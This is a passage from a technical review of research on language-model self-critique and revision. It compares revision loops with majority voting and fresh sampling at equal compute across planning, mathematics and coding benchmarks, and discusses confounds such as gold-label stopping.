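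| Problems | One attempt | Self-critique | Self-critique with voting | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | – | 92.7 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | – | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | – | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | – | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | – | 52.3 |

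On the smaller Blocksworld problems, self-critique without voting gained 36 of the 42 points that a perfect critic would have added. In 2023, GPT-4 had gained 15 of 48. The gain on the harder Mini-Grid problems was within the margin of error. On disguised Blocksworld, the voting critics did as well as VAL, but accuracy stayed below 40% because the planner could not produce a correct plan for most problems, even with perfect feedback.

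Much of the improvement came in the first round of revision, and accuracy rose more slowly after that. The critic rarely rejected a correct plan. Its usual mistake was still accepting a wrong one, and these errors accumulated over the rounds because revision stopped once the critic accepted a plan.

The method also worked with other models. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, improved modestly on Logistics but not on Blocksworld. Bohnet and colleagues also tried nine further domains with 21 problems each, where Gemini saw only one solved example. Accuracy rose in all nine. In the Movie domain it rose from 3.8% to 100%, but other simple prompts also solve that domain completely, so the first plans may have failed for a shallow reason that one critique could fix.

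### Which parts of the critic's prompt matter

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critic's prompt one after another, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. Each row below also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

| Critic's prompt | First plan right (%) | Final plan right (%) | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight example critiques, five votes | 57.1 | 84.6 | 14.0 |
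| No voting | 56.2 | 79.7 | 6.3 |
| No example critiques | 55.7 | 79.5 | 6.1 |
| No rules of the domain | 56.0 | 74.4 | 5.8 |
| No three-step checking procedure | 55.2 | 64.0 | 4.1 |
| No instruction to verify each action | 56.1 | 57.5 | 3.4 |

The gain almost disappears with the last prompt. That prompt still asks the critic to verify the plan with a "chain-of-thought", meaning written step-by-step reasoning, so a general request to reason was not enough to preserve the gain. But the drop to 57.5% is the combined effect of all the removals, so the experiment does not show the effect of removing only the instruction to verify each action while keeping the rules and the procedure.

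Each round takes one call to plan and one to criticise. With the poorest prompt, the loop stopped after 1.7 rounds on average, compared with about three for the prompt that had rules and procedure but no examples. This suggests that the poorest prompt did worse because its weaker critic approved plans sooner, including many that were wrong.

The appendix shows why the procedure might help. A critic that writes out the state after every action has already written down the facts it needs to check the next one. The critic can also make some mistakes and still reach the right verdict, because one correctly identified fault is enough to reject a plan. In the worked example, it rejected the first draft of the plan after correctly noting that one block lay under another, though it also falsely stated that the lower block was not on the table.

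### Why the two sets of results differ

The studies used different models, but the prompts also explain part of the gap. Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with the critic prompts from the 2024 study and only one solved example for the planner. The table shows accuracy before and after self-critique.

| Problem written in | Critic fills in a form | Critic thinks step by step, then fills in the form |
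|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% to 19.2% | 20.3% to 29.7% |
| PDDL | 40.3% to 47.3% | 39.2% to 65.0% |

The later model gained almost nothing when the problem was in English and the critic only filled in a form, but it gained 26 points when the critic checked plans step by step in the formal language. A similar change from form-filling to step-by-step checking had not helped GPT-4 on Blocksworld, so the model must matter too. The early negative result was therefore a fair finding about GPT-4 with those prompts, but it does not generalize to all language models.

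An answer key helped to build the later critic, but this cannot explain much of the gain. Bohnet and colleagues produced the prompt's eight example critiques by running their method on training problems and keeping only those whose verdicts agreed with a validator. The key therefore shaped the prompt, but it gave the critic no information about the test problems. The critic did about as well without the examples (79.5% against 79.7%), and the Logistics and Mini-Grid results used no example critiques.

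A more serious problem is that neither the main results nor the appendices compare revision with fresh attempts using the same compute. A majority vote would be a weak substitute, because correct plans can differ in their steps and split the vote. A better control would keep the critic and its action-by-action check but hide the old plan and the critique from the planner. Both conditions would then filter equally well, so any remaining difference would come from revision. Without that control, some or all of the rise from 49.8% to 85.5% could come from the critic filtering out bad plans. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 rose from 40% to 68% by making fresh attempts with a perfect checker and no revision.

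Some evidence still suggests that part of the gain is genuine repair. GPT-4 did better with a correct critique of a Blocksworld plan than with fresh attempts, and the later critic can evidently write correct critiques. In the worked example, the change from "pick up" to "unstack" follows directly from the fault the critic named. But that example is one published run, and the GPT-4 result and the evidence about the later critic come from different models.

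It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond puzzles. Bohnet and colleagues argue that planning suits self-critique better than other reasoning does, because the problem itself supplies the constraints and the critic can follow fixed rules, in effect carrying out VAL's procedure itself. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) selects some of its tasks for similar reasons, such as logic formulas into which a model can substitute its own answer. A plan to query a company's sales data, by contrast, has no complete list of preconditions for the critic to check against.

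### Newer models on the same puzzles

The original puzzles are too easy for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The problems in PlanBench, the collection that includes the smaller Blocksworld problems, have at most five blocks and can all be solved in 16 steps or fewer. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without any added planning system, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, including disguised Blocksworld, which leaves very few errors for a critic to correct.

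Models have also become much better at judging plans. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately models judge PlanBench plans directly. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, even on a low reasoning setting. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and mostly erred by rejecting valid plans. On puzzles of this size, GPT-5 almost never accepts an invalid plan, the error that undermined GPT-4's loop.

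Some recent experiments again gave models feedback from a validator. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) translated errors found by VAL and other symbolic tools into plain-language feedback for up to five rounds. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved from 99.1% to 100% on ordinary Blocksworld and from 43.3% to 65.5% on the disguised version. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both started at zero on the disguised version and reached only about 4%. This is not self-correction, because the tools decided when to stop. The study also compares repeated revision only with single attempts. Still, the results suggest that the reasoning model could use feedback and retries on problems where the older models could not.

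*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) described 40 solvable tasks to four models in English and hid the formal rules from them. Self-Refine used about five times as many tokens as a direct answer. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained five points, GPT-4o's score did not change, and two smaller models did worse. But the experimenters allowed the critic to report only misnamed actions or objects and formatting errors, so it could not report that a block was in the wrong place. The experiment therefore tested proofreading more than plan criticism, and all four models predate reasoning models or lack their training.

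The same study tried a critic that reviewed each action before the agent carried it out and was not limited to formatting errors. It did not improve any model's success rate. Illegal actions ended 66% of the episodes on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic. More episodes ran out of time because every rejected proposal used up a turn. The critic had the same history as the agent and could not inspect the current state directly.

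*CORE* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. On 200 block-stacking tasks, Self-Refine solved 55.0% in one set of runs and 59.5% in another, while a majority vote over eight answers solved 48.0% and 54.5%. Self-Refine also used fewer tokens on average across the study's benchmarks. But the study counts calls to a verifier, so the feedback may not have come from the model alone. Majority voting is also a poor way to choose a plan when a task can have several correct ones.

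Harder puzzles would give current models mistakes to correct. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. In single attempts without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, leaving about a third unsolved, while the best conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when every meaningful name was replaced by a random string. Some valid plans ran to hundreds of steps, so an action-by-action critique would be long and take a lot of compute. None of these newer studies tests whether a reasoning model does better when it reads such a critique than when it starts afresh and the same critic only filters its plans.

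## Revision compared with more sampling at equal cost

The Blocksworld experiments rarely compared revision with fresh attempts on the same budget. Such comparisons are more common on mathematics and programming problems. Small models usually do better with more fresh attempts, while some larger models do better when they check and revise their work, especially on planning tasks and code.

### How an equal-cost comparison works

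Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls, enough for seven independent attempts and a majority vote. Wang and colleagues argued for this comparison in 2024. According to Mirzaei, they tested seven prompting strategies on six datasets, using models from Mistral 7B to GPT-4 and a shared limit of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens, and majority voting often did best. But they used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no margins of error, so some of the differences could have been noise.

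In July 2026, Mirzaei repeated the comparison with statistical tests and a closer match of costs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the revision method on every question and count all the tokens the model writes, including critiques and discarded drafts. Call the average per question C.
2. Sample 16 independent solutions to each question.
3. Draw N of the 16 at random, take a majority vote, and record whether it is right and how many tokens those N solutions contain. Repeat this 200 times for each of eight values of N between 1 and 16. The averages form a curve, V, of accuracy against cost.
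4. Read the curve at C, using a straight line between the two nearest points.

Each method then gets one number:

gap = accuracy of the method − V(C)

For example, Qwen2.5-7B solved 90.1% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt of about 285 tokens, and 93.4% with a vote over 16 attempts. Self-Refine generated 1,374 tokens per question, nearly as many as five attempts, and solved 88.7%. That is 3.6 points below the 92.3% that straight-line interpolation gives for a vote using the same number of tokens. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then flattens, so the interpolation slightly underestimates the vote and, if anything, favors revision.

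Counting only output tokens also favours revision. The input for a revision includes the old answer and often a critique, whereas a fresh attempt needs only the question. Mirzaei could reconstruct the input for one of the tested methods, in which the model picks the best of eight solutions. This method used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for the vote. Counting this input widened the method's largest loss from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

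Either revision or sampling can finish sooner. Independent attempts can all run at once, while each revision has to wait for the previous draft, but a large vote is also slow when few attempts can run in parallel. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, ran four attempts at a time on one graphics processor. Their mix of revision and sampling took a median of 78.5 seconds per competition problem, while a vote with the same accuracy took 176.5 seconds. Much of the time saved came from revising less text than the vote required, and from a decoding method that checks unchanged passages in blocks. At equal waiting time, the vote reached the same accuracy with less than half the computation.

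A revision loop could repair errors better than fresh attempts do and still score below a majority vote, because the vote both adds attempts and chooses among them. A negative gap therefore doesn't prove that the model repaired nothing.

### Small models on mathematics

Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. He ran seven methods on each of the two smaller models and four on the largest, which makes 36 comparisons across the two question sets. No method had access to the correct answers. Because the published version of Reflexion never retried on the 1.5B model, Mirzaei added a forced version that always reflects and retries three times.

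No method reliably beat the vote, and methods did reliably worse than the vote in ten comparisons. All ten involved a model inspecting its own output. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the vote and each of the three methods that work this way, with reliable losses in bold.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B | GSM8K, 3B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH-500, 1.5B | MATH-500, 3B | MATH-500, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
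| Self-Refine | −6.3 | **−4.7** | **−3.6** | −6.3 | −5.1 | **−6.3** |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | **−5.3** | **−5.5** | **−9.0** | −4.2 | **−10.1** |
| Model picks the best of eight | **−7.7** | −4.9 | −2.6 | **−8.1** | **−14.1** | −2.4 |

A loss is called "reliable" here if it remains statistically significant after correction for testing several methods on the same model and dataset. Only two losses remain significant after a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons: forced Reflexion at 7B and the best-of-eight method at 3B, both on MATH-500. With 150 questions, the experiment can typically detect differences of five or six points, so it can't rule out a small benefit for any one method. The consistent direction is more persuasive than the individual results, although the 18 gaps in the table are not independent because they share questions and baseline samples.

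Self-Refine's final accuracy matched that of a single answer generated without random sampling in five of the six settings and was 2.6 points lower in the sixth. Three rounds of criticism and rewriting therefore produced no net improvement, either because the revisions left the answers unchanged or because corrections and new errors cancelled out. The vote improved accuracy with the same number of tokens. Forced Reflexion did not beat the single answer in any setting.

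A limit on output length may have inflated some of the losses. Mirzaei cut off every model call at 1,024 tokens, so some long MATH-500 solutions ended before the answer and counted as wrong. A vote can still produce the right answer when a few solutions are unfinished, but a revision method that returns only one answer fails if that answer is cut off. On the 109 questions that every method finished at 7B, Self-Refine's loss shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically reliable. Best-of-eight moved from 2.4 points below the vote to 2.7 above it, a reliable gain. These 109 questions exclude the longer and harder ones, so they aren't a fairer sample, but the results weaken the case against using a 7B model as a judge.

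### Choosing an answer and counting answers

The best-of-eight method allows a stricter test because the samples can stay fixed while only the method of selecting the final answer changes. Mirzaei took the same eight solutions the model had judged and instead selected the final answer by counting how many solutions gave each answer.

| Model and dataset | Model chooses | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
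| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting did clearly better at the two smaller model sizes. At 7B the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The 1.5B model picked the first solution about three-quarters of the time, so it often seemed not to compare the solutions.

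The larger model narrowed the gap with majority voting mainly by agreeing with the majority more often. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model overruled the majority on 55 of 150 questions and the 7B model on 24. When the 7B model and the majority disagreed and one of them was right, the model was right only a third of the time. It would have to be right more than half the time to beat the vote. Mirzaei therefore predicts that larger untrained models won't overtake the vote unless this proportion rises, though 24 disagreements are too few to establish a trend.

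This test measures selection, but it bears on revision because a critic has to recognise a wrong answer before a planner can usefully repair it. The prompt called only for the solution most likely to be correct. A critic that checks each solution separately, as the later Blocksworld critic checked each action, might do better.

### Rereading a failed program

Verma's experiment with three Qwen coding models starts from programs that have already failed, so it comes close to the working definition of self-correction. The models retried under four conditions. The first gave the model only the original task. The second added its failed program and a notice that it was wrong, with no further detail. The third added the test output, including the failing input and the expected result. The fourth also told the model to diagnose the fault in prose before rewriting the program.

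The middle condition is a control that tests whether rereading the old program has an effect apart from the information in the test output. The table gives the number of initially failed tasks that each model eventually solved, calculated from the published pass rates.

| What the model saw | 1.5B (164 failures) | 3B (152 failures) | 7B (110 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 69 | 68 | 42 |
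| Failed program, told it was wrong | 46 | 42 | 35 |
| Failed program and test output | 46 | 52 | 38 |
| Failed program, test output and diagnosis | 46 | 55 | 45 |

The two smaller models did worse when they reread the failed program. The test output gave no statistically reliable benefit over the bare notice at any model size. The 7B model did slightly better with a written diagnosis than with fresh attempts, by three programs, but used two and a half times as many tokens. Verma matched the conditions by number of attempts rather than tokens, which favors revision. At 1.5B, fresh attempts used 63,000 tokens in total, while revision with test output used 129,000.

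The likely cause is copying, which Verma calls anchoring. When a model could see its failed program, 33% to 68% of its retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh. Longer prompts don't explain the penalty, because adding solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect. The reduced precision of the models' weights doesn't explain it either, since the penalty at 1.5B was about the same at full precision.

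DeepSeek's coding models also showed a penalty for rereading, of 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 points at 6.7B. Across six model configurations, the penalty was smaller where the model's first attempts were better, with a correlation of 0.96. Six configurations are too few to support a general law, but the pattern makes sense because a program with one wrong boundary condition is a useful starting point, unlike one built on the wrong algorithm.

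This seems to conflict with GPT-4's results on Blocksworld, where a correct critique worked much better than a fresh attempt. However, the feedback on Blocksworld was more specific. The plan validator identified the action that failed and the fact that made it illegal. A failed test shows, for example, that the program returned 7 instead of 9, and the model still has to find the faulty line. The coding models were also much smaller than GPT-4, so their failure to use test output may not extend to stronger models.

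### Revising every attempt before the vote

An agent can also combine the two approaches by revising several independent attempts before the vote, which limits the damage from any single bad revision.

*Refining Over Resampling* reports large gains from this design on five mathematics benchmarks. The experiments used four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and ran eight attempts for four rounds each. On average, accuracy was 4.5 to 12.5 points higher than with a vote over eight unrevised attempts. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH-500.

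The paper acknowledges that revision and voting had very different budgets. Under its procedure, revision used 104 generations per problem, while the vote used eight. A further test suggests that the critiques contributed only a small part of the largest gain. Without them, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% on MATH-500, so explicit criticism accounts for 2.4 points of the gain and everything else, including repeated rewriting and the extra computation, accounts for 26.2.

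The paper's detailed example also doesn't show revision correcting a wrong answer. The correct angle is 28°, and the chosen attempt gives 28° before and after every revision. The critique presented as fixing the attempt proposes the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle negative. The corrector doesn't use this equation and derives 28° another way.

Bilal and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Refining Over Resampling*, later tested a related method at equal compute, counting the arithmetic operations for every token the model read or wrote. The method starts with four attempts and prompts the model to correct each one, or to copy it exactly if nothing needs correcting. Once a revision matches its input word for word, further revision can't change it, so the method stores the answer and starts a new attempt. It finishes with a vote over the stored answers.

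With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the largest budget, the mixed method tied with majority voting on three of five competition benchmarks and scored lower on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. Majority voting could sample about 97 attempts per MATH-500 problem, while the mixed method started only 16. Most of the mixed method's gain over its four initial answers came from fresh attempts, which added 3.0 to 6.0 points. Revising the initial answers added at most 2.5 points.

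On MATH-500, the model's revisions turned 663 wrong answers into right ones and 357 right answers into wrong ones. These repairs did not beat the vote, because the same computation would have produced many more attempts. A version with a separate critique step made 244 repairs and 258 regressions, so asking for explicit criticism made the revisions worse in this case. Repeatedly extending an answer with random sampling was worse still, with accuracy falling from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew.

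Across models and benchmarks, the balance of repairs and regressions predicted well which method won. Where revision broke more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones, the vote led by 8.7 points on average. Where repairs exceeded regressions by more than 0.25% of revisions, the mixed method led by 1.3 points. Two of the mixed method's biggest wins had little to do with reasoning. Only 37% to 41% of the samples from one Gemma model put the final answer in the required box, and revision raised this to at least 98%. A reminder about the format might have achieved the same gain with less compute.

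### Revision that beats filtering

The strongest evidence for revision comes from *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The method samples several answers and has the same model check each one against the task. If the model rejects an answer, it uses its earlier answers and critiques to write a new one, repeating this until it approves an answer or reaches a limit. The method then chooses among the final answers by vote. The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro, with further runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two Gemini 2.5 models and two Qwen models.

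The study also includes a filter-only version, in which the model checks fresh attempts in the same way, discards those it rejects, and votes on the rest without revising any. The study therefore tests the same critic with and without revision, which is close to the control missing from the favourable Blocksworld experiments. The table shows Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy with fixed settings, followed by the number of tokens it wrote per problem, in thousands.

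| Task | Vote only | Filter, then vote | Revise, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 49.9% (35) | 60.6% (45) | 68.5% (48) |
| Scheduling meetings | 48.8% (56) | 55.7% (73) | 59.6% (63) |
| Predicting a program's test output | 54.3% (17) | 64.9% (30) | 77.8% (21) |
| Logic and spatial puzzles | 52.2% (46) | 58.7% (50) | 60.7% (30) |
| MATH-500 | 87.8% (47) | 88.7% (47) | 89.3% (25) |
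| AIME mathematics competition | 32.2% (83) | 28.3% (84) | 33.3% (81) |

Revision scored higher than filtering on all six tasks and used fewer tokens on five. The trip-planning result is uncertain because filtering's score varied by almost ten points across three runs. Revision's leads in scheduling and predicting test output were much larger than the variation between runs. Revision made little difference on the two mathematics sets, and its lead over plain voting on AIME was less than one problem out of 60.

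The scheduling result has another weakness: Chen and colleagues counted answers as equal only if they matched exactly. Two valid schedules can differ, so a vote over fresh schedules may understate how well resampling performs. This problem does not affect the result on test output, where each problem has a definite answer. Revision even beat an idealised version of resampling there, in which the experimenters used the answer key to pick a right answer whenever one appeared. Revision therefore reached right answers that fresh attempts never produced, which neither filtering nor extra luck can explain.

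Longer reasoning might explain part of the gain. Judging by the token counts for test output, a first attempt averaged about 165 tokens and a check about 430. The model may have traced the program properly for the first time while checking its answer. If so, a longer first attempt could have reached the same answer, and the gain would come from longer reasoning rather than from noticing a mistake. The study has no control for this.

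Chen and colleagues' published curves of accuracy against cost favour their method slightly more than the table does. For each budget, the curves show the setting that scored best on the test problems, out of 500 combinations of samples and rounds for their method and 100 sample sizes for plain voting. The table uses fixed settings, so their method gains no advantage from having more options.

Revision also helped a reasoning model, though usually by less. With up to a million tokens per problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in reasoning mode scored 83.8% on scheduling with revision and a vote, and 73.4% with a vote alone. On the other five tasks, the advantage was 0.7 to 3.3 points.

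### Revision guided by scores and tests

Some studies compare revision with best-of-N, which draws N fresh attempts and picks the best one instead of the most common. *Review, Refine, Repeat* (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with an equal number of model calls. It introduced Iterative Agent Decoding, in which the model sees the best and worst attempts so far before making a new one. A scoring program or another model ranks the attempts. The method revises a single sequence of attempts and doesn't vote at the end.

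One task was to turn a rough sketch into a web page. With Gemini 1.5 Flash and two calls, the new method scored 24.8 for layout and best-of-N scored 21.5. With six calls, the scores were 26.8 and 25.8, so the new method's lead shrank from 3.3 points to 1.0. Self-Refine, which relied on the model's own feedback, stayed between 19.5 and 20.0.

The score that guided these revisions measured similarity to the reference page, so it is a form of answer key. The result therefore shows only that revision can use such a score efficiently. The revision prompts also included parts of earlier pages, so revision and sampling used different amounts of compute even with the same number of calls.

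Chakraborty and colleagues tried to rule out luck by making the model's output nearly deterministic. Best-of-N then stopped improving at about 21.9, while revision continued to about 26. They conclude that feedback rather than random variation drives the gain. But nearly deterministic sampling makes fresh attempts almost identical, so best-of-N is a poor baseline in this test. Each revision also changes the prompt, which gives the model a new starting point, and some of the gain could come from that alone.

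Their shopping task comes closer to ordinary use, because a language model judged the agent's actions. The agent searches an online store for a product with certain features. GPT-4o completed 40.3% of tasks in a single run, 41.1% with a vote over three samples and 44.7% with three rounds of feedback. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 29.3%, 30.3% and 38.3%, respectively. Some feedback prompts also told the agent which action format to use and to focus on key product attributes. The baseline could have received that advice from the start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's ability to find its own mistakes.

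Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, gave the model a growing list of errors to avoid. In each round, the model wrote attempts using different strategies, picked the best, and compared the others with it to find lessons for the next round. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B both reached 100% with a vote over 64 rounds, ahead of a vote over 64 independent attempts. The comparison matched the number of attempts but not the number of tokens, and with so few problems, a small lead is only a few answers.

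The programming results on 203 hard problems are more informative because they separate the gain from strategies and lessons from the gain from running tests. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 63.5% in one attempt and 66.5% with strategies and lessons. Running tests it had written itself raised this to 73.9%. For o3, the figures were 57.1%, 61.6% and 71.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from tests, which are environment feedback. The final scores were two to four points above those of another method that repeatedly combines earlier attempts, but Zhuang and colleagues did not report a version in which fresh attempts could use the same kind of tests.

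Strategies and lessons raised the share of attempt sets containing at least one correct program by two to seven points over independent sampling with the same number of attempts. Earlier attempts therefore helped the model write better later ones, apart from any help with selection. The model may have learned from its errors, or the instruction to try different algorithms may have made the attempts more varied. o4-mini changed its approach after 82% of failed rounds and 74% of successful ones, so whether it changed depended only weakly on whether the round had succeeded.

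Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, offers a simpler version of the same comparison. Planning once succeeded in 12.5% of episodes, replanning in 36.1%, and a single plan with the same total amount of search as replanning in 48.6%. The planners were not language models, so the figures can't be carried over to written critiques. But they show how comparing replanning with only one short planning run can make the effect of extra search look like a benefit of replanning. Replanning has a distinct advantage when the block moves in a way the planner did not predict, because extra search at the start can't reveal that.

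### Why the results differ

The studies that favour revision differ in what they compared it with and how they matched the cost.

| Study | Models | Compared with | Cost matched by | Vote after revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, Claude 3.5, Qwen | Voting, with and without filtering | Output tokens | Yes |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o | Best-of-N or voting | Model calls | No |
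| *Refining Over Resampling* | Four open models, 1.5B to 8B | Vote over eight attempts | Not matched | Yes |
| Bilal and colleagues | Seven open models, up to 9B | Voting | Arithmetic operations | Yes |
| Zhuang and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B, o3, o4-mini | Voting for mathematics, another revision method for code | Attempts or rounds | For mathematics only |

Model size explains part of the pattern. Most of the clear losses come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the more convincing gains come from larger ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with revision than with voting on MATH-500 and could not solve any trip-planning problems, but it benefited from revision on the logic puzzles and test-output problems. Revision can also hurt large models. One round lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH-500 from 94.8% to 91.0%.

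The task seems to matter at least as much. Two rounds of revision raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 10.9 points on trip planning and 4.0 points on MATH-500. A trip has explicit requirements, such as three days in Amsterdam and a direct flight to the next city, and the model can check them one at a time. To check a mathematical solution, it often has to solve the problem again, with the same chance of making the same mistake.

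Critic quality follows the same pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro detected 94% of its wrong trip plans, and 98% of the plans it rejected were wrong. On MATH-500 it detected 62% of its wrong answers, and 68% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash made few errors on MATH-500, and only 15% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Most of its revisions therefore started from a right answer, which revision could only leave right or make wrong.

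The way a system combines its answers also affects the result. Self-Refine returns one answer, so if a late revision makes that answer worse, the system returns the worse answer. A vote over several revised answers can still pick the right one, which may be why revision did better in combined systems than alone. But each revision uses computation that could have generated another answer for the vote. On mathematics with small models, the extra votes usually help more. When the correct answer is rare among fresh attempts, more votes can make a common wrong answer more likely to win, and revision has a better chance of helping.

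One MATH-500 problem from Bilal and colleagues involves identifying the curve described by an equation. The curve is an ellipse, but majority voting chose "circle" by 34 votes to 27. One attempt under the mixed method also began with "circle" and kept that answer through two revisions. The third revision kept a derivation that had correctly identified an ellipse and replaced the contradictory ending. After the remaining attempts, "ellipse" won by 13 votes to 5. Revision corrected an error here that majority voting did not, but the two methods had the same accuracy across MATH-500.

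## Other effects that can look like self-correction

Comparing methods at equal compute rules out extra computation as the reason for a gain, but it doesn't rule out several other explanations. The loop may stop based on the answer key, or the critic's prompt may contain an instruction missing from the planner's prompt. A second attempt can also give an answer where the first gave none, and some loops never revise anything. Each of these effects has a control that can detect it.

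### Stopping at the first right answer

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing any task, and an experimenter reruns only the tasks it failed. Half of those succeed on the second try, which raises the score to 75%. Another rerun raises it to 87.5%. The agent hasn't corrected itself, because each attempt had the same chance of success and made no use of earlier ones. The gain comes from using the answer key to decide which results to keep.

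In 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* showed how much gold-label stopping matters. It used three benchmarks where earlier papers had reported large gains: GSM8K, HotPotQA and CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. The model reviewed its answer, wrote feedback and answered again, for at most two rounds. One condition used gold-label stopping, while in the other the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

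| Model and benchmark | First answer | With gold-label stopping | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
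| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every score rose with labels, but without them no model ended with a higher score than it started with. Models other than GPT-3.5 answered only 100 or 200 questions per benchmark, so some of the small drops could be due to chance.

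The CommonSenseQA results can be compared with random guessing. A model that is told its answer is wrong and then picks at random among the options it has not tried would fix, on average, half of its errors in two rounds. This would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with labels. It would raise GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached with labels.

Using labels to stop revision once an answer is right also hides regressions, because right answers are never revised. Without labels, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of GSM8K problems, and its changes made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

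The same study compared multi-agent debate with voting on GSM8K. Three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after two rounds of debate, which took nine responses in total. A majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. A vote over three scored 82.5%, so the debate added almost nothing to what a vote on its three opening answers could have achieved.

Researchers still use gold labels to decide when an agent should stop retrying. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version of Reflexion that allowed up to seven trials and stopped at the first correct answer. Accuracy rose from 38.3% to 46.0% on HotPotQA and from 75.7% to 84.7% on GSM8K. On FEVER, where the agent labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, it rose from 62.2% to 78.4%. Simhadri warns that the reported accuracy and token use are optimistic,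 because a deployed agent would have no labels for deciding when to stop.

The same study tested two methods that used no labels. Voting over three runs scored 44.4% on HotPotQA, close to Reflexion's 46.0%, with about 60% as many tokens. Letting the model review its finished run once and rewrite the answer gained 0.9 points on HotPotQA, 1.5 on FEVER and 10.2 on GSM8K. The single review gave the model fewer chances than Reflexion did and did not let it search again, so comparing the two does not isolate the value of the labels. But the GSM8K result shows that scores can also improve without labels.

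The simplest control is to use a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the label. If an experiment's stopping rule must use the label, the same rule should apply to fresh attempts, as it did in Verma's test of coding models.

### Instructions that arrive late

Suppose the critic's prompt in the revenue task includes the rule that cancelled orders do not count, but the planner's prompt omits it. The second plan will be better than the first, but only because the critic passed on an instruction the planner should have had from the start. A critic that can read documents hidden from the planner creates the same problem.

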